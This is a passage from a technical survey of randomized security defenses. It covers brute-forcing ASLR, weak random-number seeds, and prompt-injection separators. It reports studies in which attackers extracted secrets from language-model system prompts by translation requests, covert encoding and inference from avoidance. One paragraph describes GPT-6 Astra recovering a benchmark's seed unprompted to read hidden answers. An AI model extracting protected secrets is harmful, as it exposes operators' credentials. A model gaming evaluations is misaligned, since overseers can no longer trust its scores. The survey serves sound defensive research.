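An attacker can also guess a secret one part at a time. A four-byte secret has 2^32 possible values, or about 4.3 billion. If the system somehow confirms each byte separately, the attacker needs at most 256 guesses per byte, or 4 × 256 = 1,024 in total. A fifth byte would multiply the number of possible values by 256 but add at most 256 guesses to this attack.

In *Hacking Blind* (2014), Bittau, Belay and colleagues applied this to servers that replace a crashed process with one that has the same memory layout, as Apache did in the attack by Shacham and colleagues. The only feedback they needed was whether the process had crashed. The table shows how many requests they needed on average to defeat ASLR.

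| System | Entropy | Guessing the whole value | Learning it in parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit Linux | 16 bits | 32,768 | 512 |
| 64-bit Linux | 28 bits | 134 million | 640 |
| 64-bit Mac OS X | 16 bits | 32,768 | 640 |

The 64-bit Linux system had 12 more bits of entropy than the Mac, but the extra bits made no difference against this method. The complete attack, which also had to find useful code without a copy of the program, took fewer than 4,000 requests, or about 20 minutes.

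Ganz and Peisert (2017), in *ASLR*, ran the byte-by-byte method over 700 times on each of several operating systems to measure how much addresses varied. On 64-bit Debian Linux, they found 28 changing bits, spread over three bytes that varied freely and one that took only 16 values. Guessing such an address one byte at a time takes at most 256 + 256 + 256 + 16 = 784 guesses, compared with 268 million for guessing the whole value at once.

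An attacker can guess a secret piece by piece only if the system confirms partial guesses and the secret stays the same between them. If the server chooses a new memory layout after each crash, the bytes the attacker has already learned no longer apply. Bittau and colleagues recommend this, and say their attack can't succeed against a fully randomized program that does it.

Services that run language models can also leak prompts piece by piece. Many save the computation for the beginning of a prompt and reuse it when another prompt begins with the same text, so the first word of the answer arrives sooner. *CacheSolidarity* (2026) describes how someone who shares this cache can test possible beginnings and reconstruct another user's prompt word by word. How well the attack works depends on the length of the shared text, the size of the model, the load and the hardware. According to *Mirage*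 (2026), the most direct defense is to give each user a separate cache, but the service then can't reuse computation across users.

### Secrets that the model has to read

A language model can use a secret marker only if the marker is in its prompt, and anything in the prompt can influence what the model writes. The model might therefore reveal the marker in its output. An ordinary program can check a password without this risk. In the web agents that Choi and colleagues studied, the model even has to write an element's identifier to click on it.

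The evidence on how well models keep secrets comes mostly from system prompts, where developers sometimes store passwords and access keys. OWASP warns that a system prompt "should not be considered a secret." *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini, 2026) covers 363 models available through OpenRouter, which offers many companies' models. Each system prompt contained a random 16-character code and an order never to reveal it or confirm guesses about it. An AI agent, steered by a researcher, obtained the code from 296 models, or 86% of the 346 that could be tested.

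A uniformly random code with about 95 bits of min-entropy is very hard to guess. But for more than half of 296 models, one message asking for a translation or a simpler version of the instructions was enough to extract the code.

The 50 models that kept the code secret included some of the newest, such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. That may reflect real progress, but Serpa and colleagues point out that it shows only that their attempts failed. They counted only exact copies of the code as leaks, and one of the 50, Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro, behaved in a way that might let an attacker extract the code indirectly.

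Telling a model more firmly to keep its system prompt secret doesn't seem to help much. *Just Ask* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared the text that an attacking agent recovered from four models with their system prompts. An instruction not to reveal the prompt made the recovered text only 6.0% less accurate, and one that described the known kinds of attack made it 18.4% less accurate. However, the paper measured accuracy by similarity of meaning, while forging a marker requires the exact characters.

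### What an output filter can catch

*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (Deep, Emmons and colleagues, April 2026) reports a test with three secrets in each system prompt: an authentication token, a database identifier and an escalation code. An attacking model wrote ten prompts per round and used the answers to improve the next ten. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each disclosed all three secrets with their standard safety settings on. Gemini and GPT-5.4 took at most 10 rounds, while Claude took 300 to reach its worst result.

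That comparison used a system prompt with no added defenses, and each model was attacked by a copy of itself, so Claude may have lasted longer partly because its attacker was weaker. The tests of defenses used Gemini 2.5 Pro with its safety filters off. With a rule never to reveal credentials, it took 49 rounds for nearly everything to leak. With fixed tags around the user's text it took 84 rounds, and with security rules at both ends of the prompt it took 277.

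The exception was an output filter, ordinary code that blocks any answer containing text from the system prompt. Deep and colleagues report no leaks in 15,000 attacks, although they describe six runs of 5,000 attacks each, which would total 30,000. Several of these researchers work for Swept AI, a company that sells this kind of testing.

The perfect score is less surprising given that the filter and the scoring both searched for exact text. The filter would have blocked any answer that contained a secret word for word, and the scoring would not have counted a disguised secret as a leak. Deep and colleagues acknowledge that encoding or spelling out a secret could get it past both. Their results suggest that the other defenses also helped somewhat. With all of those defenses combined but no filter, 23 of 5,000 attacks leaked something, with a worst score of 0.10. Each secret was worth 0.30,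 so none of the 23 can have contained one.

Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026) show in *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* that an exact-match filter can miss many leaks. They placed a nine-digit US Social Security number in an AI assistant's files and used an injected instruction to make the assistant encode the digits in a feature of its writing. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, they recovered the complete number in 29 of 70 trials, though the model never wrote it openly.

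A model can also leak a secret without any injected instruction. In another experiment, Fairoze and colleagues gave eight commercial models a random number to protect, and all eight refused every direct request for it. The researchers then made harmless requests, such as for a list of numbers of the same length, and trained a small model to infer the secret from the answers. In the best cases, the small model recovered every two-digit secret from Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and 82% of four-digit secrets from Claude Opus 4.6. Eight-digit secrets were much harder, and it got at most 41% of their digits right, compared with 10% by chance.

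The proposed explanation is that models avoid the value they have to protect. If a model lists many two-digit numbers and never writes 47, then 47 may be the secret. Other numbers of the same length that were in the prompt, but that the model was not told to protect, did not leak this way. For Claude Opus 4.6, replacing a terse instruction with a long, emphatic secrecy policy raised the share of digits recovered from 5% to 64%. Gemini 3.1 Pro leaked strongly whatever the wording, while two smaller models, GPT-5.4 nano and Grok 4.1 Fast, leaked nothing measurable when the secret had four or more digits.

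A two-digit number has 6.6 bits of entropy, about the same as a choice among 84 separators. Fairoze and colleagues did not test separators, and their method relies on a secret that the prompt singles out for protection. The method also lets the attacker ask several questions about the same secret, which drawing a new secret for each request would prevent.

### A new separator for every request

The original version of Polymorphic Prompt Assembling reuses its 84 separators, so an attacker can save a leaked one until it comes up again. In 100 requests, one separator came up eight times. Dorzhiev and Liu remove this risk by generating new separators for each request. Their program uses SHA-256, a public function that turns any input into 256 random-looking bits. It hashes the same inputs twice, adding the label "BEGIN:" the first time and "END:" the second, so someone who sees the opening separator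 can't work out the closing one without those inputs. The extra work takes 2.7 microseconds per request.

Dorzhiev and Liu recorded whether the separator appeared in the model's answer and whether the attack succeeded. The first two rows of the table come from 30 runs with each kind of separator, and the other two from 100.

| Attack | Leaked, fixed pool | Leaked, new separators | Succeeded, fixed pool | Succeeded, new separators |
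|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating the boundary | 46.7% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Asking the model to repeat the boundary | 100% | 100% | 6.7% | 0% |
| Altered spelling and urgency, Llama 3.3 | 0% | 0% | 88% | 38% |
| Altered spelling and urgency, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0% | 0% | 45% | 38% |

The fall from 46.7% to zero is too large to be chance, even with 30 runs. Dorzhiev and Liu attribute it to the attacker's imitation markers no longer resembling the real ones. That is possible, but using a fresh separator can't by itself stop the model from repeating it, since the current separator is in the prompt either way. In the second row, the model does copy the new separators when asked. The new separators also look different from the old ones, and the model may be less likely to copy a long string of random characters unprompted.

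Secrecy is an even less likely explanation for the fall from 88% to 38%. No separator leaked in any of those 400 runs, and the attack was a fixed text that couldn't have used a leaked one, so the separators from the fixed pool were as hidden from it as the new ones. The same applies to an attack that splits its instruction into pieces, whose success rate fell from 87% to 13%, also without leaks. The new format is a likelier cause than secrecy, as the odds of guessing already suggested. The small drop on DeepSeek may just be chance.

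The new design is meant to stop an attacker from taking a separator from one answer and using it in a later request. None of the tests included such an attacker, but the protection follows from the design, which never uses the same separator twice.

### Leaks before, during and after use

How much damage a leak does depends on when the attacker learns the secret.

| When the attacker learns it | Fresh for each request | Kept for many requests |
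|---|---|---|
| Before sending the input | The attacker can use it once | The attacker can use it until someone replaces it |
| While the system is still working on the request | Useful if the attacker can still add text | Useful now and later |
| After the request is finished | Useless | Useful for every later request |

If a chatbot reads one message, gives one answer and uses a fresh separator each time, a separator that leaks in the answer is of no use to an attacker because it won't be used again. An agent is more exposed because it may read many documents and contact outside services while handling one request. If it keeps the same separator throughout, a leak at an early step could help an attacker who controls a document that the agent reads later. Dorzhiev and Liu suggest filtering the model's responses for anything that looks like a separator. For an agent, the filter would have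 to cover every outgoing message, not just the final answer.

They warn that logs can leak the inputs used to compute the separators. SHA-256 uses no key, so anyone who finds the time, session identifier and random bytes in a log can repeat the computation. They recommend HMAC-SHA256, a keyed hash, with a secret that the server holds and that nobody can derive from the details of a request. The logged values would then not be enough to compute the separators. A key doesn't help if the log also contains the finished prompt, because the separators are in it.

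*The Illusion of Local Privacy* (2026) lists the places where prompt data can remain after a model has answered, including the program's memory, conversation histories, logs, caches and temporary files. An access key in a system prompt can leak from any of them, and the leak matters for as long as the key works. Old logs matter little for a separator that is never used again.

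## Weak seeds and generators

If a separator is used only once, a later leak does no harm as long as attackers learn nothing from it about the next separator. Drawing each separator independently would guarantee this, but most software computes its random numbers in sequence from a seed. The fifth premise is that no attacker can use that seed to recompute the draws.

### How a seed fixes every later draw

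A pseudorandom generator keeps an internal state. Each time a program asks for a number, the generator computes one from the state and then updates the state by a fixed rule. The seed sets the first state, and nothing after that is left to chance. One of the oldest designs, the linear congruential generator, uses the rule

X_(n+1) = (a · X_n + c) mod m,

where "mod m" means the remainder after division by m. With a = 5, c = 3 and m = 16, the seed 7 gives 6, 1, 8, 11, 10 and so on, every time. Someone who knows the three constants and sees the 6 can write down the rest. Real generators have far larger states and usually scramble them before producing a number, which makes working backward harder, but the same seed still gives the same sequence. Programmers want this property for debugging and for replicating experiments.

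The seed also limits how much uncertainty the output can contain. A generator with a 32-bit seed has at most 2^32 possible sequences, however long each one is. At least one of them must have a probability of 2^(−32) or more, so the min-entropy of the whole output is at most 32 bits. Suppose a program built a separator with 96 random-looking bits, as Dorzhiev and Liu's design does, but took all its randomness from a 32-bit seed. An attacker who knew everything else would have at least a 1 in 4.3 billion chance of guessing the separator, instead of 1 in 8 × 10^28. A longer separator or an extra round of hashing wouldn't change that limit.

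Even 32 bits is an upper limit, because people don't pick seeds evenly. Holohan (2023), in *Random Number Generators and Seeding for Differential Privacy*, notes that hand-picked seeds cluster heavily on 0, 1, 42 and 1234. Seeds taken from the clock are also weak. If the seed counts whole seconds, an attacker who knows the day has at most 86,400 seeds to try (16.4 bits), and one who knows the hour has at most 3,600 (11.8 bits).

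### General-purpose and cryptographic generators

A generator can be weak even when its seed is long and well chosen, because its outputs may reveal its state. General-purpose generators are designed to be fast and to look statistically random. According to Holohan, a cryptographic generator must also prevent anyone from predicting the next bit from the previous ones or working out the state from the outputs.

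| Generator | Where it is common | Resistance to prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Mersenne Twister | Python's random module, R, PyTorch on ordinary processors | 624 consecutive outputs reveal the state |
| PCG64 | NumPy, Python's main numerical library | Researchers have recovered the state with about 20,000 hours of processor time |
| Philox | PyTorch on graphics processors | Runs a counter through a cipher that its designers weakened for speed |
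| AES in counter mode, ChaCha20 | Cryptographic software | Designed to meet both conditions |

Statistical tests can't tell these groups apart. They look for patterns in a stream of bits, but a stream without obvious patterns can still be predictable to someone who knows the algorithm. The digits of π pass the standard tests, although anyone can compute them. PCG64 and Philox both passed NIST's suite of 15 tests in the experiments in *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards*. That paper also calls PCG64 cryptographically secure, which conflicts with the state recovery that Holohan reports.

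A defense therefore needs both a seed that nobody can guess and a generator whose output doesn't reveal its state. Python's random module normally gets a good seed from the operating system's source of randomness, but an attacker who sees enough output from its generator, the Mersenne Twister, can still predict what comes next. Holohan warns that a 32-bit seed is an immediate security risk even with a cryptographic generator, because an attacker can try every possible seed.

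### How long a search takes

Guessing an address or a separator on a live system can crash a process or be noticed, but an attacker who has some of the generator's output can test seeds unseen on a private computer. Finding the seed also reveals every value drawn from it.

Carlini, Deng and colleagues (2020), in *Is Private Learning Possible with Instance Encoding?*, give a figure for the speed. They studied InstaHide, a method for training on private images without revealing them. It blends each image with several others and then flips the signs of randomly chosen pixel values. The software drew its random choices from a Mersenne Twister with 2^32 possible seeds, and the researchers could check one seed in about 0.1 milliseconds. Checking all of them takes

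2^32 × 0.0001 seconds ≈ 429,500 seconds,

or about 119 hours on one processor core. They divided the work among 100 cores and finished in a little over an hour. The table applies the same speed to other seed lengths.

| Seed | Possible values | One core | 100 cores |
|---|---|---|---|
| A number below 100,000 | 16.6 bits | 10 seconds | 0.1 seconds |
| 32 bits | 4.3 billion | 5 days | 72 minutes |
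| 48 bits | 2.8 × 10^14 | 890 years | 9 years |
| 64 bits | 1.8 × 10^19 | 58 million years | 580,000 years |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10^38 | 10^27 years | 10^25 years |

These times are for a complete search, and an attacker would find the right seed halfway through on average. Faster code or more machines could make a 48-bit search feasible for a determined attacker, but no plausible improvement would make a 128-bit search feasible.

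The seed let the researchers recompute every random choice that InstaHide's designers had made for a public challenge, and so undo the sign flips on 5,000 encoded images. They call this an implementation flaw that is easy to correct. They had already recovered the images by another method that didn't need the seed, so a better generator would not have protected the images. They also point out that the seed could not have restored the signs if the designers had removed them from the published pixel values, instead of hiding them with random flips that could be recomputed.

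### Seeds recovered from images and network weights

Image generators such as Stable Diffusion start from random noise and gradually turn it into a picture that fits the user's prompt. The noise comes from a seed and leaves a detectable trace in the finished picture. In *Prompt Pirates Need a Map*, Mächtle, Shetty and colleagues (2025) recovered such seeds as a step toward reconstructing prompts, which some people sell, from published images.

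Much of this software accepts 64-bit seeds, but PyTorch uses only the lowest 32 bits when it generates the noise on a CPU. The researchers took 50 images from CivitAI, a sharing site, and searched all 2^32 seeds for each. They found the right seed every time, in about 140 minutes per image on two server CPUs, or roughly 500,000 seeds per second. The reference software for Stable Diffusion 3.5 was weaker still because it picked seeds from a range of only 100,000. The researchers recovered all 1,000 of the seeds they tried there, in an average of 85 seconds each.

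The researchers already knew that the 50 images were vulnerable. Their broader claim, that about 95% of the seeds on CivitAI can be recovered this way, is based on an easier test with 895 images, in which the program had to pick the right seed from a list that also contained 100,000 wrong ones.

PyTorch also has an optional extension for secure random numbers. In its seeded mode, it encrypts the output of a Mersenne Twister. Mächtle and colleagues conclude that this doesn't fix the problem, because there are still only 2^32 seeds to try. They propose ChaCha20 with a 256-bit seed instead. This would make the noise step about eight times slower, but that step takes at most 0.037% of image generation time, so the total would grow by less than 0.3%.

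In November 2026 a language model found seeds by itself. *Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming* (Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani, 2026) presents a benchmark in which a model has to analyze or change small neural networks by working directly on their weights, the numbers a network learns in training. In early versions of some tasks, the starting weights came from a Mersenne Twister with a 32-bit seed, and training had left a few of them unchanged. GPT-6 Astra detected this and tried to recover the seed in 25 cases. In the 15 where it succeeded, it regenerated the starting weights and read off the hidden answers. In one case it calculated the generator's complete internal state, all 19,968 bits, instead of searching for the seed.

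The researchers discarded those results and rebuilt the tasks. GPT-6 Astra's score then fell from four out of five to zero on the task that asks the model to name a classifier's shuffled outputs. The flaw was in the benchmark and endangered nobody, but the model had found the seed without being told to look for one, which suggests that recovering a seed no longer takes a specialist.

None of these recoveries was an attack on a language model defense, and such a defense would usually give an attacker less to work with. An image, a set of encoded pictures or a file of weights contains thousands of numbers that depend on the seed, enough to tell the right seed from billions of wrong ones. SmoothLLM doesn't show users its altered copies, and a separator leaks only if the model repeats it or someone reads the logs. An attacker who sees none of the random values has to test guesses on the live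 system, where even a search of all 32-bit seeds would take a very long time.

Dorzhiev and Liu found that models repeat separators. If all the separators come from one short seed, an attacker who sees an old one may be able to calculate later ones. The seed is then a fixed secret, even though the separator changes every time.

### Suspicious numbers in a public standard

Sometimes the worry is that an insider chose a seed dishonestly, rather than that an outsider will recover it. US standards for elliptic-curve cryptography, which many systems use for digital signatures, rely on curves that everyone shares. For each curve, a standard adopted in 2000 lists a 160-bit number called a seed, whose hash determines part of the curve's equation. Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) recounts that the National Security Agency (NSA) had supplied these seeds without explanation. Skeptics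 suspected that the agency had tried many seeds until it found a curve with a weakness only it knew about. The usual, more innocent story was that an NSA employee had produced the seeds by hashing a joke about deserving a raise.

In October 2026 Anthropic showed that the curve seeds came from drand48, a general-purpose random number generator that somebody had started from the clock. The seed of the curve P-256, for example, came from a generator started at 01:52:34 UTC on August 16, 1997.

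Valsorda (2026), in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, confirmed the result with a separate program and worked out how much choice the agency could have had. The two years in question, 1997 and 1998, contain about 63 million seconds, or 26 bits of choice. The original program also rejected some candidates for reasons that nobody has explained, so Valsorda generously allows the agency a free choice among the first 16 for each starting time, which adds four bits. The total is about 30 bits. In 2017, two cryptographers described a way to plant a weakness, but it relied on 70 bits, so this finding rules it out.

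The 160-bit numbers therefore had less than 30 bits of freedom, and for over 25 years nobody could tell this from the numbers themselves. So few possibilities would be a serious flaw in a secret, but these numbers were always public. The small range is reassuring because people feared that whoever chose the numbers had too many options. The discovery doesn't expose anyone's private keys, and Anthropic says readers don't need to do anything.

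### Noise that is secret but wrong

The case of the curves concerns integrity, meaning that random numbers come from the intended process. Secrecy means only that the attacker can't predict them. A generator can have either property without the other. It may produce exactly the right kind of noise even if its seed is published, and if somebody has tampered with it, it may produce the wrong kind even though nobody can predict the output.

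Smoothing depends on integrity because its guarantees assume a particular distribution of noise. For images, the noise is normally distributed. If p is a cautious estimate of the share of noisy copies that get the most common label and σ is the standard deviation of the noise, the certified radius is

R = σ · Φ^(−1)(p),

where Φ^(−1) is the inverse of the normal distribution function. An attacker who can alter the noise so that more copies get the same label will increase p, and with it the radius, although the classifier is no more robust than before.

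*Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards* tested this on 500 small photographs by modifying NumPy's copy of PCG64. In the most extreme version, all the noise was positive, and one image's certified radius was 81 times too large. The true radius for that image was probably close to zero. If the true share were 51%, for instance, a false share of 97.9% would produce the same ratio. For 28% of the images that kept their label, the radius was at least 1.5 times too large.

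The factor of 81 and the failure of NIST's randomness tests to detect an attack concern different versions of the attack, though the paper's abstract mentions them close together. The table compares the extreme version with the two that were hardest to detect. A sound generator should pass each NIST test at least 980 times in 1,000.

| Altered noise | Largest error in the radius | Images off by 1.5 times or more | Passes in 1,000 runs of a NIST test on a million bits | Test for normal distribution |
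|---|---|---|---|---|
| All positive | 81 times | 28% | 0 | Detected |
| Slightly too often positive | 18 times | 9% | 299 | Detected |
| Slightly too close to zero | 6 times | 7% | 309 | Not detected |

All three versions clearly failed NIST's test that counts ones and zeros when it was run on a million bits. The two subtler versions passed only on shorter samples, and their pass rates didn't drop much until the sample exceeded 100,000 bits. NIST recommends a minimum of only 100 bits for this test, so someone who followed its guidance could easily miss the tampering. The version that also passed the test for a normal distribution overstated the radius by a factor of at most six, which is still a serious error in a safety guarantee but far less than 81.

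The attacker in this experiment must be able to change the defender's software or its supply of random numbers, which is much harder than sending prompts. The researchers respond that such tampering has happened before. The NSA promoted a generator called Dual EC DRBG, which became part of an official standard and the default in a widely sold cryptographic library. Documents leaked in 2013 confirmed that the agency had a program to weaken encryption standards. The generator's backdoor attacked secrecy by making the output predictable to the agency, but the same kind of access would also allow an attack on integrity.

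The experiment covered only images, but the certificates for text rely on a similar assumption. In the masking example, the guarantee depends on β, the probability that the noise hides a token. If a faulty or altered source hides tokens less often than β, the true guarantee is weaker than the calculated one, even if nobody can predict which tokens it will hide.

A cryptographic generator is not enough by itself, because an attacker can tamper with the code that turns its output into normally distributed noise. The researchers therefore recommend testing the finished noise as well as the raw bits, with samples of around 100,000, and treating that code as part of the system's trusted code.

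### Seeding advice from differential privacy

Differential privacy has a closely related problem. It protects people in a dataset by adding random noise to published statistics, so that the result would look much the same without any one person's data. Anyone who can recompute the noise can subtract it. Holohan drew up advice on seeds while working on diffprivlib, a software library for this purpose, and most of it carries over directly to defenses that rely on a secret draw:

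- For real releases, use a cryptographic source that takes its randomness from the operating system. In Python this is the secrets module, which doesn't accept a seed at all.
- Use a seeded general-purpose generator only for tests and simulations, where no private data is at risk.
- When a seed is necessary, let the computer generate it and make it long. NumPy takes 128 random bits from the operating system if the programmer doesn't supply a seed.
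- Give parallel processes separate streams of random numbers, and make sure that no two of them share one.

The last point matters for any service that runs on many machines. If each process picks one of the 4.3 billion possible 32-bit seeds at random, the chance that at least two share a seed reaches 50% at about 77,000 processes. A defense that picks a new 32-bit seed for every request reaches the same chance of a repeat after about 77,000 requests. With 128-bit seeds, it would take about 2 × 10^19 requests.

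The usual argument against cryptographic generators is that they are slow. Holohan cites measurements in which they were from 50% to 200 times slower than ordinary ones. The slowdown can matter in differential privacy, since the US Census Bureau estimated that it would need 90 terabytes of random data for its 2020 release. Prompt markers that use 16 random bytes per request would need only 16 gigabytes for a billion requests, and generating 16 bytes takes negligible time compared with a call to a language model.

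## How often the secret should change

Even a perfectly random and well-guarded draw may not protect a system if attackers can keep trying. The sixth premise, that repeated tries do not add up to success, depends partly on how long the defender keeps each draw. Attackers have time to learn a fixed draw. Replacing it for each request makes what they have learned useless, but also gives them another chance to succeed.

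### Moving target defense

Moving target defense means repeatedly changing a system's configuration, such as its network addresses, memory layout or operating system, so that what an attacker has learned goes out of date. Cho, Sharma and colleagues (2019), in *Toward Proactive, Adaptive Defense*, compare it to a shell game, in which the operator moves three cups around until the player loses track of the pea. The approach is based on the view that nobody can build a perfectly secure system, so defenders should make attacks harder and less certain to succeed.

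The defender also has to decide when to change the secret. Changing it on a regular schedule works against undetected attackers, but adds overhead even when there is no attack. Changing it only after a suspicious event adds less overhead, but the defender has to detect the event. Cho and colleagues warn that very frequent changes can interrupt the service for ordinary users. Defenses that alter prompts mostly avoid this problem, since choosing new typos or a new separator takes far less time than generating the model's answer.

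Evans, Nguyen-Tuong and Knight (2011), in *Effectiveness of Moving Target Defenses*, argue that the benefits of these defenses are often much smaller than they seem. For many attacks, the attacker doesn't need time to study the system and prepare, which is when defenders hope the system will change.

### Redrawing after every guess

In the simplest case, an attacker guesses the secret. Shacham and colleagues calculated how much redrawing the secret helps when it has n bits, all 2^n values are equally likely, and a wrong guess reveals only that it was wrong.

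- **Fixed secret.** The attacker can cross off each wrong value. The right one is equally likely to be anywhere on the attacker's list, so the search takes (2^n + 1)/2 guesses on average, or about 2^(n−1).
- **Secret redrawn after every guess.** Crossing off values is useless, because each guess has the same chance of 1/2^n. The search takes 2^n guesses on average.

Redrawing the secret after every guess doubles the expected number of guesses, which is the same as adding one bit to the secret. No schedule does better, since redrawing more than once between guesses has no further effect. For the 16-bit offset in the Apache attack, the average rises from about 32,768 guesses to 65,536, so an attack that took 216 seconds would take a little over seven minutes.

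The chance of success after a given number of guesses shows where the difference lies:

| Guesses | Fixed 16-bit secret | Redrawn after every guess |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.53% | 1.51% |
| 32,768 | 50% | 39% |
| 65,536 | 100% | 63% |
| 131,072 | 100% | 86% |

Redrawing the secret makes almost no difference to an attacker who is limited to 1,000 guesses. Its main effect is that a long search is no longer certain to succeed. Shacham and colleagues concluded that designers should work on adding entropy instead, although they noted that frequent redrawing limits the damage when a memory layout leaks in some other way.

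### Attacks that redrawing does and does not hinder

Evans and colleagues extended this analysis to five kinds of attack.

| Kind of attack | How it gets past the secret | Effect of redrawing |
|---|---|---|
| Circumvention | Uses something that the defense does not randomize | None |
| Deputy | Gets the system itself to apply the secret to the attacker's input | None |
| Brute force and entropy reduction | Guesses the secret, or uses an input that works for many values of it | At most doubles the work |
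| Probing | Gets the system to reveal the secret, then uses it | Helps if the secret changes between the two steps |
| Incremental | Learns the secret in parts | Can help a great deal |

Many attacks on prompt markers resemble the first two kinds. An injection written to look like a routine step in the user's task is circumvention, because it doesn't involve the separator. If a model under FATH's defense puts the answer to an injected instruction between the user's secret tags, the model acts as the attacker's deputy. Changing the marker more often doesn't help against either kind.

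Changing the secret helps more against probing, but the change has to come quickly. Attackers can automate turning a leaked address into a finished attack, so the defender may have only the time it takes a few messages to cross the network. A chatbot that picks a new separator for each request meets this requirement.

Incremental attacks benefit the defender most. Evans and colleagues give the example of a four-byte key that an attacker learns one byte at a time. Suppose the system picks a new key after every m guesses, so that the attacker has to start again. For m up to 259, the chance of learning all four bytes before the key changes is

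C(m, 4) / 256^4.

The numerator is the number of ways to place four correct guesses among m guesses, and each way corresponds to one possible key. The table gives the results for the values of m that Evans and colleagues plotted.

| New key after | Chance of success per key | Average guesses needed |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 100% | 514 |
| 100 guesses | 1 in 1,095 | 110,000 |
| 50 guesses | 1 in 18,600 | 930,000 |
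| 25 guesses | 1 in 340,000 | 8.5 million |
| 4 guesses | 1 in 4.3 billion | 17 billion |

If the key changes after every four guesses, learning it in parts is slower than guessing all four bytes at once, so the key has its full 32 bits of strength again. Evans and colleagues considered changing the key every 50 or 100 guesses ineffective. At the speed of the Apache attack, an attacker would have a 90% chance of success within about half an hour if the key changed every 100 guesses, and within about four hours if it changed every 50.

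Changing the secret more often is sometimes practical. Evans and colleagues cite a system that changed this kind of key every 100 milliseconds, or about every 15 guesses at that speed, and ran 14% slower than an unprotected program. They also suggest drawing a new key whenever a process crashes, but an attacker may be able to test guesses without causing a crash.

Another option is to have no secret. Evans and colleagues describe a defense that runs two copies of a program with address ranges that don't overlap, gives both the same input and treats any difference in behavior as a sign of attack. An address that is valid in one copy is invalid in the other, so knowing both layouts doesn't help an attacker. The defense requires removing every source of random behavior, which would be difficult with a language model that samples its words.

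### The Nag Factor

For some attackers, a fresh draw is an advantage. Lucas and colleagues call this the Nag Factor, a term from research on children who keep asking for something until their parents give in. They consider an attacker who needs only one success and can try cheaply and without risk. The attacker sends the same input again and again. If each fresh draw lets it through with probability p, then N tries succeed at least once with probability

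1 − (1 − p)^N.

If the defender makes a new random draw for each try, and each draw has a 1% chance of letting a particular input through, an attacker who keeps sending that input has a 9.6% chance of getting it through at least once in 10 tries, 63% in 100 and 99.3% in 500. If the defender instead makes one draw and keeps it, the attacker's chance stays at 1% however many times the input is sent, because a draw that blocks the input once will block it every time.

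Voting over several altered copies lowers p but doesn't remove the problem. In the earlier SmoothLLM example, a vote over ten copies stopped an attack 99.4% of the time. If the attacker sent that prompt 100 times, it would have about a 45% chance of getting through at least once.

Lucas and colleagues say the fixed version is guaranteed to be at least as accurate, but this is true only on average over the possible fixed draws. A particular fixed draw can fail on an input that fresh draws would nearly always handle, and it will then fail on that input every time.

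The argument also depends on the attacker repeating the same input. If a fixed draw lets through 1% of the attacker's prompts, and the results for different prompts are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 different prompts succeeds is still 63%. Fixing the draw therefore helps most when new inputs are hard to produce, or when they tend to succeed or fail together, but rewording a jailbreak is usually easy. A defender could also reuse a draw only when exactly the same prompt comes back, but the attacker could then get a new draw by changing a comma.

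### Fixed noise and fresh noise

Lucas and colleagues tested their argument with smoothing for images. They classified 100,000 noisy copies of each test photograph from CIFAR-10, split the results into groups and took a majority vote in each. They used these votes to calculate the chance that a fresh vote would be wrong, and then the chance of at least one error in a series of tries. For the fixed version, they reset the random seed before every prediction so that the noise was always the same.

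Accuracy fell as the number of tries rose when the noise was fresh, even with 100 copies per vote, but stayed level when the noise was fixed. The photographs appear to have had no adversarial changes, so the test measured only how often an attacker would succeed by chance, not how well either version resists a deliberate attack.

Lucas and colleagues separately compared fixed and fresh noise under deliberate attack and found them equally robust with about five or more copies per vote. They conclude that smoothing gets its practical robustness from combining several answers, and that unpredictable noise adds nothing. However, the mathematical certificate no longer holds if the attacker knows the fixed noise.

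Fresh noise did better with DiffPure, a purification defense that adds noise to an image and then uses a diffusion model to remove the noise along with any adversarial changes. The table shows DiffPure's accuracy under attack.

| Noise | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| The same pattern every time | 67% |
| Two patterns in turn | 83% |
| Fresh noise | 88% |

Using three noise patterns in turn worked as well as using fresh noise. Lucas and colleagues emphasize that a single pattern kept about three quarters of the original robustness, but the loss of 21 percentage points is still large. It is odd that three patterns were enough, since an attacker could easily average over them. The attack may have had trouble with noise that changed from one step to the next. If so, the 88% robustness figure overstates the protection against a better attack.

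Fixed draws can be enough in theory. *Distributional Adversarial Loss* proves that a majority vote over draws chosen in advance is likely to be about as robust as the randomized classifier, provided that the number of draws grows with the logarithm of the number of options open to the attacker. That logarithm can be manageable even when the number of options is enormous. For example, a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 10^90 suffixes of 20 tokens. If a random change breaks each suffix at least 80% of the time, then by Hoeffding's inequality, a vote over about 1,200 fixed copies has a 99% chance of stopping every suffix, even if the attacker knows all the draws. SmoothLLM typically uses about ten copies, so it still depends on keeping its draws secret until the prompt has arrived.

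### The dispute over randomized classifiers

*Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* argued in 2020 for choosing randomly between two classifiers for each input. The first is trained to resist attacks, and the second is trained on images altered to fool the first. The defense uses the first with probability 80% and the second with probability 20%. An attack that fools one should tend to fail on the other. On CIFAR-10, this mixture was 55% accurate under an attack that accounted for the random choice, compared with 42% for a single classifier trained to resist attacks.

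Those figures are averages over a single draw, so they don't account for the Nag Factor. An altered image that fools only the less likely classifier succeeds one time in five, but in ten tries it has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once. The paper's theory includes a penalty meant to represent a limit on queries, but the penalty depends on how many different inputs the attacker alters, not on how often the attacker resubmits one.

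The reported gain may not have been real even for a single try. In *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022) found a flaw in the attack, which searched for the image with the highest average loss over the two classifiers. They proved that for simple linear classifiers, this search acts like an attack on one blended classifier that may not be part of the mixture. It can therefore miss a change that would fool one of the actual classifiers.

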